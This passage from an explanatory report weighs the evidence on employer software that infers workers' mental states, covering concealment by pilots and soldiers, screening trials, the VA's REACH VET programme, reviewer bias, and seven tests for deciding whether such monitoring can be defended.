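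Participants also saw benefits. One worker said that raising wellbeing problems with a manager was shameful in her culture, and that an app showing her working hours could start the conversation. "Half the battle is bringing up the issue," she said. Others thought that combined data could help a manager argue for more staff or reveal a company-wide problem. Some wanted the technology to put employees in touch with a person who could help, instead of offering its own advice. A system might therefore make it easier for a few people to speak, but the worker's example involved her hours, which she could check and explain, rather than a guess about her mental health.

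The participants were reacting to imaginary products. Interviewers showed a list of possible harms to anyone who could not think of a concern, so participants may have raised more worries than they would have on their own. About half the participants worked on AI or data science, and 29 of the 33 worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees.

Two studies asked about emotion recognition specifically. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 US workers, who regarded it as a deep violation of privacy, and found that workers might manage the emotions they display to keep their real ones private. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023), in *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, analysed written answers from 395 US adults. Some hoped for wellbeing support or less biased treatment, but the risks participants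 described outweighed the benefits. Participants expected either to conform, such as by performing the right emotions, or to refuse, such as by leaving the job.

It is much less clear whether psychological scoring discourages workers from organising. US labour law presumes that surveillance does, so an employer generally may not even give employees the impression that it is spying on union activity. That legal presumption doesn't measure the effect. Still, workers who know that software scans for disgruntled messages have an obvious reason to plan a complaint on their own phones.

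### Pilots who hide symptoms

The closest natural evidence of what employees might do comes from occupations where admitting a mental health problem can already seriously harm a person's career. Pilots must hold a medical certificate to fly, and they can lose it after a new diagnosis. Much recent research followed the 2015 Germanwings crash, in which a co-pilot who had hidden severe depression from the airline deliberately crashed the plane.

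*Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), an article from the airline pilots' union ALPA, reports that 2,111 of 3,765 pilots (56.1 percent) in a US survey said they had avoided healthcare, mainly for fear of losing their certificate. This included flying with a symptom that needed attention and leaving information off a form. Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study* (2023) reports that 26.8 percent had misrepresented or withheld information on a written health questionnaire and 7 percent had not disclosed a prescription medicine.

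ALPA points out that the results do not specifically describe airline pilots. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents were not professional pilots, so many of them risked losing a pastime rather than a salary. The researchers recruited people partly through social media advertisements, which may have attracted pilots with a grievance about the medical rules. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour*, which compares US and Canadian surveys, describes both samples as non-probabilistic, meaning that the researchers did not select pilots at random. The surveys also covered all healthcare, both physical and mental.

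*Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,220 replies to an anonymous questionnaire sent to members of the country's main pilots' union. Of the respondents, 28.3 percent said they had not reported psychological symptoms to their medical examiner for fear of losing their certificate. One in five did not answer this question, and the share among those who did was 36 percent.

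The survey also included a standard questionnaire on current anxiety and depression. Comparing the two sets of answers shows who was hiding symptoms.

| Questionnaire result | Pilots who had withheld symptoms from the examiner |
|---|---|
| No anxiety | 184 of 693 (27%) |
| High anxiety score | 83 of 122 (68%) |
| No depression | 250 of 826 (30%) |
| High depression score | 38 of 49 (78%) |

The pilots whom medical examiners most needed to identify were thus the most likely to conceal their symptoms. This is partly unavoidable, since a pilot who has never had symptoms has nothing to conceal. But an examiner who relied on what pilots disclosed could still have missed most of those with high depression scores.

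Many of these pilots got help elsewhere. In the past year, 114 had consulted a psychiatrist or psychologist and 71 a general practitioner about a psychological problem, while only 21 had gone to a company doctor or medical examiner. Fear of the examiner did not stop all of them from seeking care, but it may have led them to talk to someone else instead.

Percheron and colleagues warn that their sample did not match the union's membership by sex or job, and that pilots with severe problems may have been either more or less likely to reply. The questionnaire screens for depression but does not diagnose it, and only 49 of the pilots who answered both questions had high depression scores. Pilots may also understate what they have hidden, even when answering anonymously.

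### Soldiers and people with security clearances

The reported rate is higher among US military pilots. Fox News' *Pilots find it difficult to reach out for health treatment* puts it at 72 percent, based on a 2023 study that appears to be *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* by Hoffman, Aden and colleagues. The larger US survey included only 261 military pilots, and the same doubts about volunteers apply.

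The best military evidence comes from *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (Warner et al., 2011), which compared what soldiers reported with and without their names attached. The soldiers belonged to a US Army infantry brigade that had returned from Iraq. All of them took the Army's routine health screening, and 1,712 also completed an anonymous survey. The rates of depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts were two to four times as high in the anonymous survey. Of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or post-traumatic stress in that survey, about one in five said they had been uncomfortable answering the routine screening honestly. If the anonymous answers were closer to the truth, the routine screening missed between half and three-quarters of these cases, in addition to any it would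 have missed even if soldiers had answered honestly.

There is less research on people with security clearances, but their fear of losing a clearance seems far greater than the actual risk. According to the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, officials refused or revoked 62 clearances solely on psychological grounds from 2012 to 2020, out of about 5.4 million decisions. These figures exclude people who lost a clearance for several reasons at once, and they do not measure how many applicants avoided treatment. But they suggest that even a tiny number of refusals may do little to reassure people who could lose their careers.

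An office worker usually has less at stake than a pilot or soldier, and no examiner has the formal power to stop them working. But pilots know which conditions can ground them and whom they can talk to. An employee may not know what a score measures, who sees it or what happens next, so it is harder for them to judge what is safe to say.

### How concealment lowers accuracy

Concealment reduces sensitivity because people who hide their distress look like everyone else. In the earlier example, 330 of 10,000 employees are depressed. Some of the 330 might hide it so well that the system flags only 10 percent of those who do, the same share as among healthy employees.

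| Depressed employees who hide it | Depressed employees flagged | Sensitivity | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 264 | 80% | 21% |
| Half | 149 | 45% | 13% |
| 78%, as among the French pilots | 84 | 25% | 8% |

The number of false flags stays at 967 in each row on the assumption that the night workers and new parents who trigger them do not change their behaviour. In practice the number could rise or fall. Fewer healthy employees may trigger a flag if they also write more cheerfully, but if they move their conversations to private phones, the system may record fewer messages and flag them as withdrawn.

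Vendors can reply that this is why employers need telemetry. People can easily lie on a questionnaire, but few can control every login, pause and change in their routine. Granger makes the related argument that habitual behaviour reveals things people do not consciously report. He has a point about some signals, such as heart rate, which an employee who cannot sleep will find hard to hide from a wristband without taking it off. But the signals that are hardest to fake are often the hardest to interpret. A late login, for example, has many possible causes. Words carry more information about mood, but employees can easily change them, and can now ask a chatbot to make a curt message sound warm before sending it.

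The employer may also be unable to see the loss. If distressed employees learn to write cheerful messages, the dashboard will show higher morale. A vendor's accuracy figure will not reveal the problem either if it comes from volunteers who had nothing to lose, or from messages written before people knew about the software. The system would have to be retested on employees who have known about it for some time, and its results compared with a confidential clinical interview or anonymous questionnaire.

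The employer may also lose information that employees used to volunteer. Five of the eight office workers whom Brun and colleagues interviewed said that talking about a stressful experience had helped them. One told her supervisor about a problem, the supervisor agreed to change a rota, and the worker's stress fell immediately because she "felt heard". The supervisor learned the cause of the stress and could remove it, which no score would have made possible. However, two of the eight were reluctant to tell their supervisors how they felt. Monitoring is most useful in workplaces where nobody talks to managers, but employees there also have the most reason to hide from it.

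### Whether openness and a say in the design help

Employers often hope to avoid these effects by explaining the monitoring, consulting staff and using the results only for support. Some evidence supports this hope, though the support is stronger for effects on attitudes than for effects on stress.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Work Surveillance* (Ravid, 2020) separated monitoring meant to help employees develop from monitoring tied to rewards and punishments. Ravid and four colleagues published the final version in 2022, pooling 94 samples. In those samples, workers had better attitudes where employers monitored more openly and less invasively, but monitoring was associated with more stress whatever its characteristics. Ravid told *Scientific American* that people will "find ways to reassert their freedom" when someone takes it away.

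Consultation has worked better in laboratories than in companies. Experiments by Alge and by Douthitt and Aiello found that people reacted less badly when they had some influence over the monitoring. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, by Siegel, König and Jörg, tested a similar idea with questionnaires from 391 industrial workers at 29 German organisations. Stress was higher in organisations with more monitoring, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale for each additional monitoring practice on a list of 15. Neither supervisors who involved staff in decisions nor an influential works council clearly weakened that relationship.

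A supportive purpose did not clearly help either. In organisations where workers saw the monitoring as a way to help them develop, more monitoring went with lower satisfaction, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With only 29 organisations, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the researchers suggest that Germany's strong legal protections may leave good management less room to help. Supervisors' behaviour mattered in its own right, as workers whose supervisors listened to them were considerably more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.56.

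Explaining why a company monitors its employees may not make the monitoring more acceptable. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes a study by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which people judged a heavily monitoring company to be less ethical, and the usual justifications did not change their judgment. Showing employees their own data can also backfire. The 2022 meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar found a correlation of 0.27 between monitoring and stress when the system gave people feedback, and a correlation close to zero when it did not. That feedback was generally about work performance, so a private message about sleep or workload might have a different effect.

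Removing the consequences looks more promising. In the French survey, 659 pilots said they would report their symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that their careers would not suffer, and 188 said they would not. These were only stated intentions, and airlines could not easily offer such a guarantee to a pilot who was unfit to fly. An employer with a wellbeing product could come much closer by having an outside service hold the results and giving managers no access. Employees would need much less trust to accept this than to accept a promise that managers will use the scores kindly. The experiment by Wolff and colleagues also supports withholding the results from managers.

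### Measuring the effect in one workplace

An employer can measure how its own staff react to monitoring. The California Labor Lab recommends assessing workers' mental health before and after an employer introduces surveillance technology, with workers taking part in the assessment. To separate the system's effects from those of a bad winter or layoffs, the employer could introduce it in a few randomly chosen departments and compare them with the rest.

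Useful measures include the number of people who contact the counselling service, the volume of messages in monitored channels and the number of complaints that employees raise together. An outside body should collect the counselling figures and report only totals, or the measurement could discourage people from asking for help. The most direct check is to ask the same questions anonymously and with names attached, as Warner and colleagues did in the Army. If the gap between the two sets of answers grows after the system starts, that is a sign that more employees are hiding how they feel.

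Small employers will struggle to detect anything but a large change. If 25 people out of 500 normally contact a counsellor in a year, the total could fall to 18 by chance. Even a clear fall could mean either that fewer employees need help or that fewer dare to ask for it, and only the anonymous answers can show which.

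## Checking whether acting on a flag helps the employee

An employer can respond to a flag in many ways, from an automated message to a call to the police. The flag is equally likely to be wrong whichever response the employer chooses, but a mistake does much more damage with some responses than with others. Even when the flag is correct, the response can leave the employee worse off.

### What each response could do

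| Response | What a true case may gain | What a wrongly flagged employee may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private message | A prompt to seek help, which they can ignore | Some peace of mind, and trust in the employer |
| Contact from occupational health | An assessment and a route to treatment | Time, and some privacy |
| Talk with the manager | A lighter workload or different hours | Privacy, and perhaps the manager's confidence |
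| Closer monitoring | Nothing directly | More privacy, with more chances of another false flag |
| Loss of access | Protection from doing damage they would later regret | The ability to work, and colleagues' trust |
| Suspension | A break from a stressful workplace | Reputation, daily contact and perhaps pay |
| Call to emergency services | Possibly their life | Safety and dignity, if the visit goes badly |

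The trials described below tested only messages and contact with clinicians, so the other rows rest on reasoning.

A manager can change an employee's workload, which a clinician usually cannot. But a manager who hears that software flagged an employee as possibly depressed will find it hard to forget, even if the flag was wrong. The manager could instead ask about something visible, such as two missed deadlines, without using the software's score.

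Closer monitoring, loss of access and suspension mainly protect the organisation. Cutting off access for someone who is deleting shared files makes sense whatever their state of mind, and the IT department can restore it quickly if the deletion turns out to be authorised. Suspending someone because of a depression score is much harder to justify, because it takes away routine and the company of colleagues, which a depressed person may badly need.

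A call to emergency services requires evidence of immediate danger, such as a message describing a plan for suicide, and a high score is not such evidence. Before calling, somebody should read the message in context and, if there is time, try to reach the employee. In the United States, police officers often carry out welfare checks and have sometimes shot the person they came to help.

### Screening followed by advice

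Trials of workplace screening are the best available guide to whether finding distress early improves health. They used questionnaires, not telemetry, so they show what happens after a reasonably good test identifies someone as distressed. *Workplace mental health screening* (Strudwick, Gayed and colleagues, 2023) found only eight such trials, with 2,940 employees in total.

In three of the trials, employees who screened positive received feedback, advice or a referral. Their symptoms were only 0.07 standard deviations better than those of the comparison groups, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.29 better to 0.15 worse. This difference is not statistically significant, but because there were only three small trials, a modest benefit is still possible.

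Few people may have acted on the advice. In one trial at a Dutch hospital, 151 nurses and other health workers screened positive, and 51 of them visited the occupational physician. Only 18 of the 35 who later answered a question about the visit said they had received any advice.

A much larger trial in the British armed forces also found no benefit. In *Post-deployment screening for mental disorders and tailored advice about help-seeking*, Rona, Burdett and colleagues (2017) randomly divided 434 platoons, with about 10,000 members, into two groups after they returned from Afghanistan. Everyone answered a questionnaire on a laptop. One group could see private advice based on their answers, such as to visit a medical officer, while the other saw only general advice. Ten to 24 months later, the two groups had similar rates of post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and alcohol misuse. The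 tailored advice also did not lead more people to seek help.

Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, analysed data from a German trial of something even closer to an automated flag. The 1,178 participants were adults who had scored 10 or more on an online PHQ-9 and had no recent diagnosis of depression. They were randomly assigned to receive no result, a standard message or a message tailored to their symptoms. Earlier results from the trial had shown that the messages neither reduced depression nor led more people to get treatment. This may be because 87 percent of participants already thought they were, or might be, depressed.

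The new analysis looked for harm. Interviewers reached 820 participants and found that 37 percent did not have major depression. The messages did not make these wrongly flagged people more likely to be misdiagnosed or treated unnecessarily. This is reassuring about private messages, at least when researchers send them about questions that people chose to answer.

However, after a month, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent in 12.3 percent of people who got the standard message, 8.1 percent of those who got the tailored one and 6.4 percent of those who got none. The gap between the standard message and no message had largely closed by six months. It may also have been due to chance, because the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Still, an employer should not assume that an automated message is harmless.

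### Screening followed by treatment

Screening looks more useful when treatment follows. Strudwick and colleagues pooled four trials of this kind and found that symptoms improved by 0.22 standard deviations more than in the comparison groups. If symptoms follow a bell curve, about 59 percent of the employees offered treatment would do better than the typical employee in the comparison group. The reviewers had low certainty in this result, and its confidence interval (0.02 to 0.42) overlaps the one for advice. Take-up ranged from 5 percent for online self-help to 100 percent for educational sessions, and was 90 percent for care management by telephone.

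That telephone programme is the strongest evidence for acting on a screening result. Wang, Simon, Avorn and colleagues (2007) describe it in *Telephone screening, outreach, and care management for depressed workers*. Employees of several large US companies answered a short questionnaire about distress, and those who screened positive could take a second one about depression. The researchers randomly assigned 604 of the employees who screened positive on both to the programme or to usual care. Clinicians from a behavioural healthcare company phoned the employees in the programme, helped them find therapy or medication and encouraged them to continue with it. Employees who did not want to see anyone in person could have therapy by phone.

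According to a summary by NEJM, the US medical publisher, 26 percent of the programme group had recovered from depression after 12 months, compared with 18 percent of the usual-care group. In the programme group, 93 percent had kept their jobs, compared with 88 percent of the usual-care group. Those in the programme also worked about two more hours a week, but their job performance was no better.

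The trial tested the care rather than the screening, because the researchers had screened both groups. Strudwick and colleagues point out that offering the same therapy to any worker who wanted it might have worked equally well. The participants had answered mass invitations and agreed to take part, whereas telemetry flags people who have not volunteered. The researchers also excluded people with suicidal thoughts or a history of mania, so the results do not apply to the most acute cases.

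At England's depression rate, the example system correctly flags 264 of 10,000 employees and wrongly flags 967. If all 264 received care like this and responded as the volunteers did, about 21 more of them would recover within a year than with usual care. The employer would have approached about 46 healthy people for each extra recovery. That might be acceptable if a clinician called each person discreetly, but it would be hard to justify if their manager summoned them.

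The benefits may also fade. In a trial at a Dutch bank, employees who received psychological treatment after screening had less sick leave in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by five years.

None of the eight trials reported on harms, so it is not known how often workplace screening leaves someone worse off. One hint of harm comes from a Belgian hospital trial. An online questionnaire selected the 20 percent of staff with the most worrying answers for a consultation, while everyone in the comparison group was invited to see the physician. Employees in the online group trusted the physician less.

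### REACH VET

The best-studied algorithm that prompts outreach is REACH VET, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) launched nationally in 2017. The VA runs a health service for about six million patients a year. The original model used 61 variables drawn from diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital visits, earlier suicide attempts and other records. Each month it flagged the 0.1 percent of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. According to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, that was about 6,800 people a month in 2021.

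A coordinator sees the flag on a dashboard and alerts the patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and contacts the patient. The clinician might write a suicide safety plan with the patient, arrange more frequent contact or help with a stressful event. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that clinicians tried to contact 43 percent of flagged patients in March 2017 and 99 percent in September 2021. In September 2021, 89 percent of these efforts to contact patients succeeded.

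It is hard to measure whether acting on a flag helps, because the model tends to flag people at their worst, and many would improve anyway. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, therefore applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015 to find patients it would have flagged before the programme existed. They compared changes in these patients over time with changes in patients flagged in 2017 and 2018. They also subtracted the changes in patients just below the threshold for a flag, to allow for other changes at the VA.

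The flagged patients completed slightly more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among those without a recent safety plan, the share who received one rose by about eight percentage points. The share with a recorded suicide attempt fell by five points after adjusting for age and sex and by two points without that adjustment, so the size of this benefit is uncertain. The patients were not randomly assigned, and some trends already differed between the groups.

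The researchers found no effect on deaths. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients (0.28 percent) had died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 similar patients (0.25 percent) before the programme. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed more patients for up to two years and again found no difference. They estimated that the risk of suicide was 8 percent lower over two years, but the confidence interval ran from 32 percent lower to 24 percent higher. They calculated that detecting a 10 percent reduction over one year would require about 1.4 million patients. An employer with 10,000 staff could therefore never find out whether its programme prevented suicides.

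*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* finds that the model also missed 98.1 percent of suicides, and puts its positive predictive value for suicide at 0.05 percent, or one correct flag in 2,000. False flags do less harm here than they would at work, because a wrongly flagged patient usually receives only extra attention from a clinician.

In June 2025 the VA introduced a new version of its model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors that identifies cases better than the old one. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that it also takes account of military sexual trauma and partner violence, which the old model did not, and no longer uses race or ethnicity. The evaluations of care and deaths were done on the old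 model.

Clinical outreach can also do harm. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) describes a trial with 18,882 US outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts. Some were offered care management, some were offered brief online training in skills such as mindfulness and paced breathing, and the rest had usual care. Over 18 months, care management did not reduce self-harm, and patients offered skills training had a 29 percent higher risk of self-harm than those who had usual care. The maker of a wellbeing product that responds to distress with a breathing exercise should therefore have to show that the exercise is safe.

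### Why a health service is different

The VA contacts people who are already its patients, about a subject they expect it to raise. The caller is a clinician with access to the patient's history, a duty of confidentiality and treatment to offer. An employer usually has none of these, and it decides whether the person keeps their job. An employee may therefore feel threatened by a call that a patient would take as concern.

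A health service can also check its predictions. The VA uses national death records because it found that reports from its own sites identified only about one in three suicides among its patients. Researchers have retrained the model on recorded outcomes for veterans involved in the legal system, a group with a high suicide rate. But an employer rarely learns whether a flagged employee was depressed, and should not have access to the medical records that would show this.

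### What a human reviewer can check

Vendors often say that a person reviews every flag. The reviewer can catch some mistakes by checking whether the data belong to the right employee, whether a change of shift explains the late logins, whether a message saying "I can't go on like this" was about a spreadsheet, or whether the employee's project required a large download.

The reviewer cannot tell from the logs whether an employee is depressed. Reading more messages further invades the employee's privacy and may only produce more ambiguous evidence. Asking colleagues spreads the suspicion. A clinician who talks to the employee can learn much more, but having that conversation already means acting on the flag.

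People also tend to defer to a computer's judgement, which is called automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments and found that it affected experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions did not prevent it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 percent. A manager with no medical training who is reading ambiguous messages is less likely to notice an error than a radiologist looking at a scan.

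Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a true flag after too many false ones, as Axelsson warned about security alarms. An employer could test for both problems by asking reviewers to record their opinion before they see the score, and by mixing in some records that the software did not flag. If reviewers find concerning behaviour as often in the unflagged records as in the flagged ones, their agreement with the software is little evidence that its flags are correct. The records should not include names, since this test exposes more employees to scrutiny.

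### Why unresolved flags teach the system nothing

A vendor can improve its software only by finding out which flags were correct. Suppose a manager talks to 100 flagged employees, and 10 say they have been feeling low while 90 say they are fine. Some of the 90 are hiding their distress. If the vendor records all 90 as false positives and retrains the software on them, the software will get worse at finding people who hide distress. If the manager instead confirms every flag that seems plausible, retraining will make the software predict the manager's opinion.

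The employer's response to a flag can also change the outcome. A flagged employee who gets help and stays well may look like a false positive, while a healthy employee who becomes anxious after a suspension may look like a true positive. If nobody follows up with unflagged employees, the employer never learns how many cases the system missed.

A better check would be to invite a random sample of flagged and unflagged employees to a confidential interview with an outside clinician, who would give the employer only totals. For a common condition such as depression, a few hundred interviews could roughly estimate the flag's accuracy. For psychosis or suicide, even interviewing the whole workforce would find too few cases to do this.

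### Safeguards, and how much evidence supports them

The first safeguard is a clinician who does not report to management. The successful telephone programme used an outside healthcare company, although no trial in the review compared outside clinicians with managers. Strudwick and colleagues note that companies' own occupational health services ran many of the screening programmes, which may have led employees to hold back. If an outside service holds the results, its clinician should suggest a workload change only if the employee agrees to involve the manager.

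Employees also need notice before scoring starts and a real choice about whether to take part. In the British military trial, 35 percent of the screened group declined to see their advice, but about 83 percent of those with probable post-traumatic stress, depression or anxiety chose to see it. Letting people refuse may therefore exclude fewer of those in need than an employer would fear. *Values and preferences related to workplace mental health programs and interventions*, an international survey, found that respondents recommended screening less than any other type of workplace programme, though they saw possible benefits if employers introduced it carefully and for the whole workforce. The survey did not measure whether screening improves employees' health.

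Giving employees access to the data and a right to challenge the flag is recommended, and in some places legally required, but nobody has tested in a trial whether this protects wrongly flagged employees. It is recommended because employees often know of an explanation that is missing from the data, such as a new medicine or a sick parent. To use that knowledge, they need to see which records raised the score, how often such flags are wrong and who has seen theirs. They should not have to reveal their medical history to prove that they are well, and whoever hears the challenge must be able to withdraw the flag.

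Neither deleting flags nor keeping employees' files clean has been tested. Deleting a score from the dashboard achieves little if a manager has already copied it into an email or marked down a performance review because of it. Flags could expire automatically after a few weeks, with an outside body keeping a sealed copy in case the employee wants to bring a claim. An independent auditor could then sample mistaken flags and search personnel files, emails and later performance ratings for traces of them.

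## Deciding whether the monitoring can be defended

Safeguards limit the harm a flag can do, but they don't settle whether employers should score people's states of mind at all. Some people who do this work have thought hard about that question and still believe employers should.

### The argument for watching

In *The Psychology of Insider Risk*, Shaw (2023) defends monitoring employees' messages, although he writes that reading them went against his belief in privacy. He changed his mind after seeing hundreds of cases of murder, suicide, sabotage and espionage that he thinks someone could have prevented by paying attention to what people wrote. Shaw is a clinical psychologist and former intelligence officer who holds 12 patents on software that looks for signs of risk in such messages. He was also one of the two researchers behind the study of ten computer attackers described earlier.

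He argues partly from a duty of care. If an employee writes about suicide in the company chat, and the company has software that could have found the message, the family may reasonably ask why nobody looked. The argument is stronger when other people are in danger. An airline's passengers, for example, never agreed to risk their lives for a pilot's privacy.

Defenders also point out that colleagues often notice trouble and keep quiet. The reasons Lang lists include loyalty, fear of retaliation, fear of getting someone fired, and the assumption that somebody else will speak up. None of these would stop software from issuing an alert.

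Shaw describes limits on his own practice. Employees consent to the monitoring, people read less than 1 percent of messages, and a group that usually includes managers, lawyers and human resources staff decides whether to refer a case for investigation. He says the team clears or helps the vast majority of the people it identifies, and that he has not heard of anyone with signs of suicide who did not appreciate the contact.

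These assurances are weaker than they sound. The software has to process every message to choose the few that people read. "Cleared or helped" combines false positives with true ones, so it doesn't show how often the software is right. An employee who resented the call might not tell the employer.

### The argument against

People normally decide for themselves whom to tell about their despair, if anyone, and when. Software that infers a mental state takes that decision away, even from someone who has written nothing about their feelings. Greater accuracy makes the intrusion worse, because the employer then learns something true that the person chose to keep private.

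Consent is also doubtful because employers have power over employees. Shaw observes that people who know they are being monitored change how they write for a while, then return to their old habits. This may keep the software useful, but it works best once employees have stopped thinking about what they agreed to.

Stigma makes being identified more harmful to workers. Lang cites a survey in which half of workers were concerned about discussing mental health at work and a third worried about the consequences of seeking help. Security programmes can add to that fear by treating distress as a threat. The US guidelines for security clearances, as Lang quotes them, list self-harm and suicidal behaviour alongside violent, deceitful and exploitative behaviour. Shaw suggests treating suicidal thoughts as a possible step towards other insider harm, and names three people involved in espionage who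 had considered suicide.

Three such cases are no basis for estimating what share of suicidal people become spies, though it must be tiny. Shaw acknowledges that his framework cannot explain why other people with the same warning signs never do harm, and that finding out would require research with control groups.

### Seven tests

An employer can turn these arguments into tests, which assume that the law permits the system. The tests are in this order because there is little point in checking who can see a score before knowing whether it measures anything.

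| Test | What the employer must show | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Named condition | Which condition or event the system detects, and over what period | Stop, because nobody can check the rest |
| 2. Valid signal | Good results on similar employees, against a sound ground truth | Keep it off real staff, except in a trial with volunteers |
| 3. Predictive value | How many false flags to expect for each true one, and why the planned response is still worthwhile | Choose a gentler response, or none |
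| 4. No less intrusive means | Why a survey, an access limit or an offer to everyone would not do as well | Use the less intrusive method |
| 5. Meaningful choice | That employees know about it and can refuse without penalty | Make it optional, or show that danger to others justifies compulsion |
| 6. Separation from management | That nobody who decides on pay, promotion or dismissal sees personal results | Stop collecting results that identify anyone |
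| 7. Evidence of benefit | That employees, or the people at risk, are better off than without it | Run it only as a trial with an end date |

A system that fails either of the first two tests should be rejected, however kind the employer's intentions. An employer can often fix a failure on the next four by redesigning the system. The last test is the hardest to pass. Even the US veterans' health service, with millions of patients, found no effect of its suicide flags on deaths. Demanding proof in advance would rule out nearly every new system, including good ones, so a trial is a fair compromise for a system that has passed the other six tests.

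### Explicit statements and hidden states

None of these tests should delay a response to a plea for help. If an employee writes to her manager that she plans to kill herself tonight, the manager should try to reach her and get help at once. She chose to tell someone, and her message is direct evidence of the danger. A threat to hurt a colleague also calls for action, without first explaining the writer's mental state.

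Explicit words can mislead too, since people joke, quote songs and exaggerate. But a manager can usually clear this up by asking about the message, which the employee knows she sent. Asking about a score that software derived from late logins and short replies is much harder. The employee cannot explain a pattern she has never seen, and the question reveals that the company has been speculating about her mental state.

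Visible behaviour can also justify a response without a diagnosis. Lang gives the example of an employee with slurred speech, unsteadiness and confusion, who may be drunk or have diabetes and dangerously low blood sugar. Either way, someone should check on the person immediately, without presuming the cause.

Software that searches everyone's messages for explicit statements falls between these cases. It infers less than a risk score does, but it still processes the messages of people who have said nothing alarming. It would also miss many people at risk. Shaw notes that a large share of people who die by suicide never mention killing themselves. An employer that runs such a search must have someone ready to respond at night and at weekends. Employers would do better to start with a well-publicised crisis contact and training for the managers who receive such messages.

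### Covert scoring of all staff for instability

This system fails the first test because "instability" does not name a condition. The employer therefore cannot choose a base rate or a ground truth, or decide whether a flag calls for a doctor or a security guard.

An employer should not secretly monitor employees for signs of mental instability, even as a trial. Naming a specific condition would not make the monitoring defensible, because employees still couldn't refuse it or correct its mistakes without knowing about it. A manager also couldn't offer help honestly, because they would have to invent a reason for the conversation.

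A secret investigation of one person, based on evidence of a serious offence, differs from this kind of monitoring because it starts with something the person appears to have done.

### A score limited to data access

An insider-threat tool can work without inferring an employee's mental state. For example, it might flag large transfers of confidential files to personal accounts by people who have resigned. Such a transfer is a specific event, and the log records it almost directly.

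Suppose 200 people with access to valuable files resign in a year and ten of them take files they should not. A tool with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent would flag eight of the ten and 19 of the other 190, so about 30 percent of the flags would be right. That is enough to justify asking the people flagged what the files were for, but not accusing them.

Lang points out that someone who opens files outside their job may be a thief or a conscientious colleague trying to learn more about the organisation. He recommends removing the flag on a person quickly once a check shows that they pose no threat, because it can stigmatise them among staff who see the data.

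Employees can't opt out of this kind of monitoring, but the employer is protecting its own files and can tell everyone what it records. A security analyst should see each flag before the line manager does. To check whether the tool works, the employer can plant test transfers, count how many the tool catches, and record how many of the real transfers it flags turn out to be innocent.

This is the easiest of the five cases to defend if the score stays within its limits. Vendors may offer to improve the score by adding the tone of messages, sick leave or signs of stress. Any of these additions would make it a psychological score, and the employer would have to repeat the tests from the first one.

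### Team-level wellbeing figures

A team average seems much safer than a personal score, and the planned response is usually mild. If the average makes a team look overloaded when it isn't, the worst result may be an unnecessary meeting about workloads.

But even with a minimum group size, team averages can reveal one person's score. Suppose a team of seven has an average burnout score of 60, and the next week, after one person leaves, the other six average 55. The totals are 420 and 330, so if nobody else's score changed, the person who left had a score of 90. An employer can reduce this risk by using larger groups and withholding new figures when only a few people have joined or left.

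Averaging scores across a group reduces random error. In a group of 25, the error in the average is about a fifth as large as the error in one person's score. Averaging does not remove errors that everyone in the group shares, so a team that writes in a second language may look cold every week, however large it is.

The fourth test is the main obstacle. An employer can use an anonymous survey to ask people whether they have too much work, and payroll records already contain overtime and unused holiday. Both can produce team figures without software scanning anyone's messages. An employer could defend survey results for groups of a reasonable size. To defend figures derived from chat, it would have to show that they reveal problems that the survey and payroll records miss, and that managers then fix those problems.

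### A voluntary tool that only the employee sees

A tool that reports only to its user avoids much of the danger, because a wrong answer never reaches anyone with power over them. *TrustmeWatcher* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that records which applications a person uses and their keyboard and mouse activity. Software on the person's own device estimates six states, including stress and engagement, plus overall wellbeing, each from 0 to 6.

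The researchers trained the model on records from 17 office workers and tested it on later days from the same people. Its mean squared error was 0.78, compared with 0.85 for predicting each person's own average. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.88 and 0.92 points on a seven-point scale, so the activity data improved the estimate by only about 0.04 points.

The tool also lets users choose a target score and suggests how they could have divided the past hour differently, for example with more writing and less media. These suggestions could mislead users, because someone who writes more on good days will not necessarily feel better by writing more. A second phase of the study is meant to examine how people use the explanations.

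An employer that tells users how little the estimates add could defend offering such a tool as a kind of diary, but not as a test for depression. The tool should show where to get help whatever the score, because a reassuring result might lead an unwell person to put off seeking it.

Privacy also depends on who owns the device. On a company laptop, an administrator may be able to open the tool's files even if the tool never sends them anywhere. The employer should therefore have no way to find out who installed the tool, who declined it or what it recorded.

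### What Germanwings could have known

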